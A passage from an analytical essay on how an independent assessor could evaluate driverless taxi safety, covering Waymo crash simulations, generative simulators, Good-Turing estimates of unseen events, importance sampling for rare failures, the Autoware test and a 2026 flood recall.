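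The 82% is more informative, but 39 cases are few. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 92%, which accounts only for chance. The simulation also favored the car in some ways. The roads were dry wherever the police had recorded the surface, the sensors performed at their average level, and most of the surrounding traffic, which could have blocked the car's view, was missing. On the other hand, the simulated drivers never braked before a crash, as real drivers often do, and this made crashes harder for the car to avoid. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the car avoided some crashes only narrowly, so slightly different conditions could have changed the result.

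We also can't turn these percentages into a death rate, because the sample is drawn from situations that human drivers failed to handle. It leaves out situations that people handle easily but the software might not.

Another problem is that the original drivers, with whom the software is compared, may have been drunk or distracted. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used a harder benchmark, a computer model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. Over 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal collisions, Waymo's software removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and the model driver removed 84%. The software left less than half as much risk as the model driver, but an attentive, unimpaired driver would have had much of the same advantage over the people in the original crashes.

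Waymo's live record offers a rough check on the Chandler results. Through June 2026, Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48%, from 169 to 88. Each rear-end crash involves one vehicle that hits and one that is hit, so a car that never ran into anyone but was hit from behind as often as a human driver would have about half as many of these crashes, which is close to the live figure. The Chandler simulations showed the same pattern, but they were of fatal crashes rather than injury crashes, and five rear-end simulations are too few to prove much.

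### Generative models

In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on a generative model, which learns from examples and then produces new ones. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos to generate scenes a user can move through. Waymo's version produces camera images and matching lidar data, the distance measurements that the cars make with laser pulses. Engineers can control a scene with a written prompt, by arranging the road and the people on it, or by changing the car's route.

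Waymo says this lets it explore situations its fleet has never observed. Its examples include an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, snow on a tropical street and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Genie 3's training videos presumably contain many elephants, even if the fleet has never encountered one. The scenes seem to recombine familiar things in unfamiliar places. The announcement doesn't show the model extrapolating to a kind of object or behaviour that was absent from its training.

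An engineer also had to ask for the elephant, so someone had already foreseen that condition. The model adds details that nobody specified, such as how the animal moves and where it stops, and one of these might expose a fault. But the details may be wrong, and there are few if any real lidar recordings of elephants on roads to check them against. The announcement gives no measurements of how closely the generated scenes match reality.

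A simulator that can draw floodwater doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for it. Waymo published a simulated scene of a flooded cul-de-sac in February 2026, two months before one of its cars failed to stop for a flooded road. Waymo may never have simulated that kind of flood, or the simulated car may have behaved better than the real one.

The model can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations with lidar, which is more promising for finding events nobody thought of. The videos come from roads Waymo has never driven and from people who have never seen its list of hazards. But people tend to keep videos of striking events, so a collection of them can't show how often anything happens.

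Lu and colleagues train another generative model, a neural network, only on risky moments from human crash data. The network compresses each moment into a few hidden variables, and the researchers create new risky moments by sampling and interpolating between those it has learned. The network receives each moment as seven numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of the tested car and one other road user. These numbers don't record dangers such as low sun or a third vehicle blocking the view.

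*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents a similar tool, CrashSim. Its simulated drivers tend to brake as a collision approaches, as real drivers do, which makes its crashes more believable than those of two earlier tools, whose drivers mostly accelerated. But the researchers judge CrashSim by how closely its output resembles recorded crashes, so a believable crash of a completely new kind would count against it.

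All these models create scenes by recombining familiar elements, two of them by design. This is still useful because many unforeseen conditions are new combinations of such elements. An assessor can give the company credit for finding those combinations, but should not accept a generated scene as a sample of what the system will encounter next on the road.

### Estimating how much is missing

No collection of situations comes with a list of what it lacks, but a log of real events contains a clue. If many types of event have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. The statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

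$$P(\text{next event is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of events in the log and $N_1$ is the number of types that appear exactly once.

To see why it works, we can remove one event from the log and check whether its type appears anywhere else. If it doesn't, that type would have been new to someone who had only the rest of the log. If we repeat this for every event, the events with new types are exactly the $N_1$ events whose types appear once. They make up $N_1/N$ of the log, and we can expect about the same share of future events to be of types we haven't seen.

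Suppose the taxi company has logged 100,000 unusual events, and 40 types appear only once. The chance that the next event is of an unseen type is 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and logs an unusual event every 100 miles, it will log 40,000 events a week, about 16 of them of types missing from the log. Some of those 16 may be of the same new type.

The result depends heavily on how the company defines a type. If its engineers count a dog, a deer and a horse separately instead of recording them all as "animal", more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The company could therefore improve its figure just by using broader categories, so the assessor should agree the definitions before anyone counts.

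The estimate also doesn't measure severity. All 400 novel events might be harmless, such as people in unusual costumes, or one might be deadly. It assumes that future driving will resemble the driving in the log, which stops being true if, for example, the fleet moves to a city with trams. The events must also come from the road, because in a simulation engineers choose how often each type appears, and the number of types that appear only once reflects those choices.

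### Why a clean score loses its meaning

Engineers normally fix any error they find in simulation. Brad Templeton (2017) points out in *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* that every car should therefore end up with no simulated errors, except those its developers have dismissed as mistaken or too rare to matter. A perfect score then shows that the engineers have worked through the tests, but little about how the car would do in situations they haven't tried.

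Suppose an assessor draws 300 scenarios at random from a large pool that the engineers have never seen, and the car fails six. The engineers repair the faults and run the same 300 again, and the car passes them all. If it had passed all 300 on its first attempt, the zero-failure rule would have put its failure rate across the pool below 1% at 95% confidence. The second run doesn't support that claim because the engineers had already seen those scenarios when they made the repairs, so the assessor needs to draw 300 new ones.

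It is hard to keep supplying new tests. An emissions test can be repeated because knowing the limit doesn't make an engine cleaner, but Templeton expects testing firms to need new scenarios every time. He also expects the new scenarios to become stranger as simulators include more of what happens on real roads. Very strange situations may be a poor measure of how well a car drives. Developers will probably pay more than governments for dangerous new scenarios, and a scenario loses most of its value once every customer has fixed the problem it exposes.

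Software that learns from data can pass old tests because it was trained on them, even if no one intended to cheat. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe training on safety validation data as clearly undesirable but say it can still happen through a data management mistake. An assessor should therefore keep some test scenarios where the developers can't access them.

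Engineers can still use old tests to catch a repair that breaks something else. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, one release had more simulated collisions than the previous one because the newer software braked earlier in some situations. Waymo's engineers could examine the change before the software reached the public.

### Checking fidelity

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes two ways a simulated test can mislead. If the simulator is easier than the real world, it creates false confidence by missing failures that would happen on the road. It can also raise false alarms by reporting failures that wouldn't happen there, and engineers then waste time on faults in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous and harder to notice, because nobody has a failure to investigate.

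Sensor data is often hard to simulate well. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which draws on interviews at several companies, reports that developers find lighting, shadows and reflections costly or difficult to reproduce. A simulator can be good enough to test how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing whether it detects a pedestrian. The developers expect newer techniques, including world models like Waymo's, to narrow the gap between simulation and reality but not close it. The software tested in simulation can also differ from the software in the car. Engineers compress neural networks to run on the car's computer, so they have to test the compressed version again.

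Simulated people can also behave unrealistically. Lu and colleagues note that drivers in traditional rule-based traffic models are too accommodating and vary much less than real ones. A taxi that merges safely among them might not do so among impatient commuters. Models trained on real traffic produce more varied behavior, but those in the Leeds study also produced unrealistic crash rates.

Repeatable results can also be misleading. When the Waymo researchers simulated each Chandler crash five times, the car either crashed in all five runs or avoided the crash in all five. This shows that random variation inside the software and the simulator made little difference, but not that a real car would be so consistent, because the simulated sensors always performed at their average level. If a real camera sometimes detects a vehicle half a second late, the five runs don't capture that risk.

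Realistic physics seems to matter less than one might expect for finding ordinary programming faults in simulation. In *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?*, Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues (2017) went through fewer than 400 changes to the navigation software of Mana, an outdoor research robot, and found 33 bugs that its developers had fixed. They then asked whether a crude simulator that didn't model inertia or slippery ground could reproduce each one.

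| Result | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced in simulation | 11 |
| Reproducible in theory | 21 |
| Not reproducible | 1 |

The exception involved mechanical vibration as the robot turned on the spot. The 21 bugs in the middle row are weaker evidence. Eleven were general programming errors, such as memory leaks, which the researchers considered outside the scope of simulation testing. The others affected a function that no longer existed, needed a sensor that the simulator lacked, or appeared only in an unrealistic configuration. The researchers also knew what each bug was before they tried to trigger it, and the sample excluded bugs that nobody had found.

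The study's basic simulator detected only collisions, but many of the bugs caused other failures. The robot might circle until time ran out, or reach its destination and report that it was blocked. Even if a simulator reproduces a failure perfectly, engineers will miss it unless they have programmed the simulator to detect it.

Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues later ran a stronger test, comparing simulation with a manufacturer's field trials of a farm robot. Although its physics was crude, the simulation revealed most of the software problems found in the field, including the one that caused most of the failures. It also revealed a problem that the field trials had missed, and the manufacturer confirmed that problem, according to *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, a summary by LAAS, the French laboratory that ran both robot studies. But the simulation produced some failures that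 would not happen in the real world.

Results look less favourable when the software depends on camera images. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran hundreds of matched tests with a small model car and its digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its track. They compared four set-ups:

- a fully simulated car and track
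- a real car driving on simulated sensor data
- a real car with virtual objects blended into its real sensor data, known as mixed reality
- a real car with real obstacles

The fully simulated tests understated how much real behaviour varied. Using a real car with artificial sensor data made the car's movements more realistic, but the artificial data still caused errors. Differences in sensor data affected the car's behaviour more than differences in its movement did. Mixed reality tests came closest to reproducing the real failures.

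The ranking may not hold for a full-sized taxi. The model car drove around indoor tracks with stationary obstacles, where tyre grip and braking distance hardly matter. Errors in the simulated physics could matter much more at 45 mph on a wet road. Lambertenghi and colleagues still give the taxi company good reason not to rely on simulated camera images alone when testing whether the car can detect people.

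In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) wrote scenarios and safety requirements in a formal language, which let an algorithm generate test cases in simulation. They then ran selected cases with a real autonomous vehicle on a track at an industrial testing facility and analysed the data. Their results supported the idea that simulation can identify cases worth running on a track, and that testers can systematically measure the gap between simulation and track.

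An assessor would want to see track reruns of tests that the car failed in simulation, to find false alarms, and of tests that it passed, to find passes that were wrong. Because track time is expensive, a company may be tempted to rerun only the failures. If it reruns 30 randomly chosen passes and the car passes them all again, up to about one in ten simulated passes could still be wrong under the zero-failure rule.

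### Koopman's validation budget

The rarest events are the hardest to check this way. Koopman and Wagner illustrate the problem with a hypothetical budget of 10 billion simulated miles, 100 million miles of recorded driving to supply the simulator with situations, and 10 million miles of road tests to check its results. Under this budget, each mile of road testing is used to check a thousand simulated miles.

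The next table shows how often an event would occur in each part of the budget, assuming the simulator includes it at its real frequency.

| How often the event happens | Expected in simulation | Expected in recordings | Expected in road tests | Chance that road tests never include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | Below 0.01% |
| Once per 10 million | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 37% |
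| Once per 100 million | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Once per billion | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

For an event that happens once per million miles, engineers could compare the simulation with about ten real examples. For one that happens once per 100 million miles, they would probably have none. There is also a 37% chance that the recordings would lack the rarer event. The simulator might then leave it out, which would reduce the 100 occurrences in the table to zero, however many miles engineers simulated.

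This matters because, as Koopman and Wagner warn, events that are rare individually can be common when added together. Suppose there are 1,000 types of dangerous event, each of which happens once per billion miles. The 100 million recorded miles would contain about 95 of those types. The other 905 types would together produce an event about once every 1.1 million miles, so a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would meet three or four a week. If one in a hundred of those encounters killed somebody, they would cause about 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles, which is nearly RAND's figure for all deaths in human driving.

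The company could use the Good-Turing estimate to predict roughly how often its cars would meet a type of event it hadn't recorded. About 90 types would appear exactly once in the recordings, and dividing 90 by 100 million miles gives 0.9 events of unseen types per million miles, which matches the real rate in this example. The company still wouldn't know what those events would be or whether its cars could handle them.

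*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* states that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough on its own to decide whether a car is ready. Instead of waiting 100 million miles for each rare event, a company can stage such events on a track or add virtual ones to real sensor data. Engineers could then compare a real car's response with the simulated one, but only for events they have already thought of.

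## Searching a simulation for rare failures

Even when a simulator includes a rare event at its real frequency, engineers have to run it long enough for the event to happen many times. If the taxis are safe, nearly all of that simulated driving will be uneventful. Engineers can skip most of it by making danger more common in the simulation and then correcting the result for the change. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan use this method to estimate a crash rate as part of their proposed independent assessment.

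### Why random simulation is too slow

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate in simulation is to draw each run at random from a model of normal traffic and count the failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo simulation. If $p$ is the probability of failure in one run and engineers do $N$ runs, the typical error in their estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

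If each simulated run fails with probability $p$, engineers can expect $Np$ failures in $N$ runs. The relative error in the estimated failure rate is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so 100 failures give an error of about 10%. If one run in 100 million fails, engineers need about 10 billion runs to get 100 failures. RAND used the same arithmetic for deaths on real roads to get its figure of 8.8 billion miles.

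Simulation is faster than real driving, but still too slow for 10 billion runs. If each run covers a minute of driving, they add up to 19,000 years. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reports simulating traffic up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a thousand processors would need more than seven months, and the taxi company would have to repeat the runs for its next release.

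Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, use "curse of rarity" to describe the problem that the events of interest are so rare that most of the available data contain little information about them. This rarity hampers training as well as testing. A neural network learns through many small corrections, each calculated from a batch of examples, and uneventful examples add noise to those corrections. Under a simplifying assumption, Liu and Feng show that if only one example in a million is informative, training on all the examples makes the variance of each correction at least a million times larger than training on the informative ones alone. The informative examples are hard to pick out because they include near misses as well as crashes.

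In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early demonstration of the problem, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested learned software that drove a simulated car and software that controlled a simulated humanoid body. Random testing could miss catastrophic failures entirely, sometimes even with as much computing as the training had used, so they trained a model to predict which situations were dangerous and concentrated their tests there. Good software fails too rarely to provide enough examples for training such a model, so they used failures from weaker versions, which fail more often. This search found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

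The approach depends on weak and strong versions of a system failing in similar situations. That is often a reasonable assumption, but a new release can introduce a fault that earlier versions lacked, as a Waymo release did before the school-bus violations.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to make failures more frequent and still estimate their real rate. Engineers first choose a test distribution, in which dangerous behaviour is more common than in normal traffic. They draw the runs from it and record which ones fail. They then weight each failure by how likely that run was in normal traffic compared with the test. The estimate is

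$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, I(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is everything the surrounding traffic does in run $i$, $P$ is its probability in normal traffic, $q$ is its probability in the test, and $I$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the taxi company wants to know how often its car crashes when another driver merges in front of it. In normal traffic, one merging driver in 10,000 cuts in without leaving a gap, but in the test half do.

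| The merging driver | Share in normal traffic | Share in the test | Weight of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a gap | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 |
| Cuts in without a gap | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

If the car crashes in 1% of the reckless cut-ins and never otherwise, 20,000 runs will include about 10,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash counts as 0.0002, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0002 / 20{,}000$, or one crash per million merges, which matches the true rate. With 100 crashes, the error is about 10%. Random simulation would need 100 million runs, 5,000 times as many, for the same precision.

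Longer runs are harder to handle because they contain many decisions by many drivers, and a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. Suppose a driver has a 10% chance of making some manoeuvre at each moment, and the test raises that to 20%. After 100 moments, the weights vary so much that, by the usual rule of thumb, 430 weighted runs give about as much information as one unweighted run. Liu and Feng point out that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so most earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few road users.

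### Choosing which behaviour to change

O'Kelly and colleagues used an algorithm called the cross-entropy method to find the test distribution. They trained models of human drivers on recorded highway traffic and simulated the camera images and distance measurements that the tested software would receive. The algorithm starts with normal traffic and selects the most dangerous runs from a batch, judged by time to collision. It then adjusts the settings to make similar runs more likely and repeats until the runs are dangerous enough. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation.

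In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, to train the simulated vehicles around the tested car. To overcome the curse of rarity, they cut out the uneventful moments and joined the rest. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, gives the example of keeping a moment when another driver runs a red light.

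In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same network to cause crashes. The copy trained on all the data made no progress, but the other learned successfully after the researchers removed 99.3% of the time steps from its training data.

Feng and colleagues trained a network to make the weighted estimate of the crash rate as precise as possible, because causing as many crashes as possible does not give a rate. In their test, vehicles drive normally except when selected ones make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments. Behaviour that the test leaves alone is as probable as in normal traffic, so it does not change the weight. This keeps the weights manageable on longer drives.

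In the main experiment, the tested car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.000016% of the runs in normal simulated traffic and in 0.32% of the runs in the altered traffic, about 20,000 times as often. But the number of runs needed for a given precision fell by a factor of only about 2,100, from 190 million to 91,000. This reduction was smaller than the increase in crashes because crashes in the altered traffic are weighted and don't all count equally, so more of them were needed to reach the same precision. The 91,000 altered runs would have contained about 290 crashes, compared with about 30 in the 190 million normal runs.

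Feng and colleagues checked the weighted result against 234 million random runs and found that they agreed within their margins of error. They also tried a training scheme in which the network learned from runs produced by its own latest behaviour. The network caused more crashes as training went on, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Comparing the estimate with the random runs revealed the error, but that check would take too much computation for a much safer car or a more detailed simulator.

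Feng and colleagues reported savings of 2,100 times, compared with 2 to 20 times in O'Kelly's study, but they estimated the rate of actual crashes, which are rarer than the close approaches O'Kelly's study measured. Rarer events leave more room for savings, so these figures don't show that one method is a hundred times better.

Liu and colleagues calculate which vehicle's behaviour to change at each moment of the drive. For every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, they multiply the probability that a human driver would make it by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. They add up the results for each vehicle and make dangerous manoeuvres more likely only for the vehicle with the highest total. The assessor has no access to the tested car's software, so they estimate the crash risk with a model of a human driver in its place.

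### Searching for the likeliest failure

Some searches look for failures without estimating how often they happen. Koren and colleagues applied one such method, adaptive stress testing, to driving in 2018. In this method, an algorithm controls disturbances to the tested system, such as other people's movements or sensor noise. It scores each run by how probable those disturbances are, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Over many runs, it learns to produce the most probable failure it can.

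Engineers can use the result directly, because a likely failure is usually more urgent than a far-fetched one. But the probability of the likeliest failure is a poor guide to the total failure rate. Suppose one release can fail in only one way, with a probability of one in a million per trip, and another can fail in a thousand ways, each with a probability of one in 10 million. A search that found the likeliest failure in each would make the first release look ten times worse, even though the second would fail a hundred times as often.

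A search can also produce crashes that no driver could have avoided, and these give engineers little to fix. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a search to avoid producing such crashes. They attribute a crash to the tested software only if a model of a careful and competent driver, based on a UN vehicle regulation, would have avoided it in the same situation.

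By that standard, the software was responsible for 88.7% of the crashes their search produced in simulations based on city driving, about twice the share for the best competing method. The figure depends on the model driver, since two alternatives gave 79.7% and 97.1%. When the researchers used the same search on roundabouts without retraining it, the share under the main standard fell to 57.5%.

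Setting aside unavoidable crashes helps engineers decide what to repair. But an assessor who compares the system's crash rate with that of human drivers should count them, because the human rate includes them too.

### The test of Autoware

In the second part of their study, Liu and colleagues applied their assessment to Autoware Universe, a free driving system that researchers use widely. They simulated the streets of the Mcity test track in clear daytime weather, with a 30 mph speed limit. Our taxi company's operating domain is broader and includes rain, darkness and speed limits up to 45 mph.

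The driving exam covered 14 skills. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to grade each case by how hard the car would have to brake, and left out cases that required harder braking than those drivers had managed. They ran every case three times, and a single collision meant failing that skill. Autoware failed eight skills and passed six, including stopping at traffic lights and responding to people on crosswalks.

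| Situation | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| A person crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| An oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across its path | 56% |
| Another vehicle enters the roundabout the car is in | 46% |
| The car turns right | 32% |
| The car enters a roundabout | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 3% |
| The car turns left without a protected signal | 3% |

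To estimate the crash rate, Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps of a route through the simulated town, which took around 936 hours on cloud servers. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 330 miles. Their figure for human drivers is one every 330,000 miles.

The researchers acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate can't be used to estimate how often robotaxis crash. Autoware also crashes too often to be a good test of how much importance sampling reduces the miles that must be simulated. At one crash every 330 miles, 33,000 miles of random simulation would contain about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate with a 10% error. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles for the same precision. The experiment by Feng and colleagues is better evidence that the method works on a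 car that rarely crashes.

Liu and colleagues also gave the driving software the exact positions of all surrounding objects, bypassing the part that interprets camera and other sensor data. The estimated rate therefore excludes crashes caused by misidentifying a cone or failing to detect a cyclist. A good result in such a test would show only that the software makes good decisions when it has perfect information about the objects around the car.

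Liu and colleagues then tried the assessment on a real track. A Tesla Model 3 using the company's Full Self-Driving software passed all ten cases, which covered two skills. Even if the cases had been a random sample, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Autoware drove a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles, again without using its own sensors to detect them, and crashed in several ways. In one, it had a green light and slowed for a vehicle running a red light, but still hit that vehicle. The researchers thought Autoware could have acted sooner.

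### Whether the search finds unknown failures

Liu and colleagues say that their simulated traffic reveals "unknown unsafe" events, which ISO 21448 classes as area 3 scenarios. They describe three faults that this traffic exposed in Autoware.

In a small roundabout, another vehicle edged slightly into the car's path. Autoware planned a new route around it, hit an internal error and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. It is a convincing example of an unknown failure because testers would be unlikely to think of that exact arrangement. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

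Autoware also kept going when it had right of way, even if another driver was clearly not going to yield, which led to several crashes in roundabouts. The search wasn't needed to find this problem, because a vehicle entering the roundabout was already one of the 14 situations in the driving exam, and Autoware crashed in 46% of those runs.

The remaining fault made the car stop in the middle of an intersection on a green light. Autoware had predicted that a vehicle on the cross street would drive straight through, because its prediction software did not account for that vehicle's red light. The Autoware manual already listed this limitation, so the fault belonged in area 2. It was still useful for an outside assessor to find it without having read the manual.

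So one of the three faults was clearly unknown to the developers, and it involved only a roundabout and another vehicle. The search found a new combination of ordinary elements, but a search in any simulation can only combine elements that the simulation's makers put in. The Michigan test also bypassed the car's perception, so it could not have revealed that the cameras misread a sign, even if that sign was on the simulated route.

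A simulation is also limited by how it models human error. To make simulated drivers crash, Liu and colleagues give each vehicle a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. This can produce many dangerous situations, from bad lane changes to drivers running red lights, but not a driver who sees the taxi and still loses control of their own car. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of the errors the simulated drivers can make.

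### When the model makes a behaviour too rare

A simulation can also include a behaviour at the wrong frequency. Suppose wrong-way drivers confront the taxi once every 10 million miles in reality, but only once every 100 million in the traffic model. If the taxi crashes in a fifth of these encounters, they cause 2 crashes per 100 million miles, but the simulation estimates 0.2. If everything else causes 1 crash per 100 million miles and the model gets that rate right, the estimated total is 1.2 instead of 3.

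More runs won't correct this. They reduce the random error around 1.2, so the wrong answer looks more certain. Importance sampling doesn't help either, because its weights use the same mistaken probability of meeting a wrong-way driver. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is meaningful only to the extent that normal traffic behaviour can be estimated from data.

Liu and colleagues try to get the frequencies right by adjusting the probabilities of human errors until the simulated crashes match real ones. Their simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the adjustment was meant to match crash statistics. They assume that doubling how often an error occurs doubles the number of crashes it causes. They accept that this holds only for small changes, so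 they adjust the probabilities in steps and rerun the simulation after each one.

A model can match the overall crash rate and still get the frequency of each behaviour wrong. Suppose distracted drivers and aggressive drivers each cause half of the crashes at a junction. A model could produce the same total with distracted drivers causing 90% of the crashes and aggressive drivers 10%. If the taxi copes well with distracted drivers but not with aggressive ones, the model would predict only about a fifth of the taxi's true number of crashes with aggressive drivers.

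Crash records from human-driven cars also can't show how often a behaviour occurs if driverless cars provoke it. If pedestrians learn that they can stop a driverless taxi by stepping in front of it, the company needs to know how often they do so. O'Kelly and colleagues similarly note that their traffic data contain no information about how people behave around driverless cars.

An assessor can check how much these guesses matter. In importance sampling, the assumed frequency affects only the weights, so engineers can change it and recalculate the estimate from existing runs. If they made wrong-way drivers ten times more common, the estimate in the example would rise from 1.2 to 3. When a plausible change makes that much difference, the company should collect better data on wrong-way drivers before paying for more simulation. Recalculating can't show the effect of a behaviour missing from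 the model, because its assumed probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied.

### When the search misses a group of failures

The estimate can be wrong even if the traffic model is perfect. Suppose the taxi in the merging example has a second fault that makes it crash in one in a million merges where the other driver leaves a gap. The true rate is now two crashes per million merges. The other driver leaves a gap in about 10,000 of the same 20,000 test runs, so there is a 99% chance that none of those 10,000 ends in a crash. The engineers would then estimate one crash per million merges, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%.

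In the other 1% of cases, a crash with a gap would count as almost 2 instead of 0.0002, and the estimate would jump to about 100 per million. Statisticians call the method unbiased because its estimates average out to the correct value over many repetitions of the whole test. But the taxi company runs its test only once, so it will almost certainly get the lower, reassuring estimate.

In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove that a test can underestimate the probability of failure when failures occur in two separate regions and the test concentrates on one. The estimate settles near the probability of the region it covers, and the usual measure of error looks acceptable. They warn that widely used search methods, including the cross-entropy method, carry this risk because they are not guaranteed to find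 every important region.

The Michigan method could miss faults for a related reason. It uses a model of a human driver to identify dangerous manoeuvres, so it concentrates on situations in which a person might crash. If the software freezes in a situation that any person would handle easily, the test does not make that situation more common. The roundabout fault must have been frequent enough to appear without that increase.

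Arief and colleagues propose a method that gives an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a neural network on simulated runs to separate failures from safe runs, then set its boundary wide enough to enclose all the failures, along with some safe runs. Within that boundary, they find the most likely point in each part and draw new runs around these points. The weighted result estimates the probability that a run falls inside the boundary, which can't be lower than the probability of failure.

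With enough runs, the upper limit has at most a chosen small chance of falling below the true failure rate by more than a chosen margin. If the network separates failures from safe runs poorly, the boundary encloses too many safe runs, and the limit is higher than necessary but still valid. The number of runs needed grows slowly as failures get rarer.

The guarantee holds only if the engineers know the probabilities of the simulated traffic and can change them, so it doesn't cover errors in the traffic model. Failures must also follow a pattern. If the taxi crashes under certain conditions, it must also crash when any of them becomes more extreme. This is plausible for a van that brakes ahead of the taxi, since harder braking or a smaller gap makes a crash more likely. It doesn't fit the Autoware roundabout fault, which appeared only at a particular relative position and could vanish if the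 other vehicle moved closer. Software faults are often like that, so an assessor should ask for evidence that failures follow the pattern before accepting the guarantee.

An upper limit is also a poor way to choose between two releases, because the safer one might have the higher limit. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) drops the wide boundary and uses the network's best guess at where the failures are. In a driving test, this method reached a 10% error with 43 times fewer runs than random simulation, and it cut the number of runs by a factor of more than 600 in a test of software that recognises traffic signs. The estimates were much closer to the true rate than the upper limits were, so the taxi company could use them to choose which release to develop further. They come without the guarantee, however, which makes them weaker support for a claim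 that the failure rate is below a stated figure.

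## Estimating the risk from conditions nobody listed

The assessor still has to allow for the risks that a simulation leaves out. Many people believe these risks are the most serious, because the worst failures seem to come from conditions that nobody foresaw. If they are right, the taxi company's work on known hazards does little to prevent the worst outcomes.

### The selection argument

Engineers repair the faults they know about, so unforeseen faults should make up a growing share of those that remain, even if they started as a small minority.

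Suppose the company starts with 1,000 faults in conditions its engineers foresaw and 100 in conditions they didn't. If repairs remove 95% of the foreseen faults, 50 of those and all 100 of the others remain, so the share of faults in unforeseen conditions rises from 9% to 67%. Engineers also tend to repair the most dangerous faults first, so unforeseen conditions could account for an even larger share of severe failures.

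The result depends on how well the repairs work. If they remove only 80% of the foreseen faults, 200 remain and the unforeseen share is a third. After Waymo's trouble with closed lanes and school buses, an assessor can't assume the higher success rate.

It also depends on whether "unforeseen" means that nobody could have foreseen the condition or only that this team didn't list it. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in a system's training data, and accepts that every mistake a driverless car makes without an equipment defect would then involve an edge case. This definition may help engineers decide what data to collect, but it makes the claim about the worst failures true by definition. Tech Brew (2026) uses the term more conventionally and notes that many robotaxi mishaps, including those around school buses,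 aren't edge cases because the situations are fairly common.

An assessor can usefully ask whether a competent outsider could have listed a condition that the company missed. If so, the company can reduce the risk by paying outsiders to look for unlisted conditions.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo said the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The water swept it into a creek, according to the San Francisco news site SFist.

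FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in force in the area that day. The radio station WDBO reported that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the same city on 4 April, and that cameras in Austin had recorded Waymos stalling on a flooded street.

Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the creek incident, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. Four days later its safety board decided to recall all 3,791 cars capable of driverless operation. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a final repair. It described the restrictions as "additional", which suggests that it was already keeping its cars away from some places likely to flood.

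SFist suggests that Waymo had overcorrected after earlier versions of its cars sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. This is a guess, but making a car drive through puddles to avoid obstructing traffic may also make it more likely to drive into a flood.

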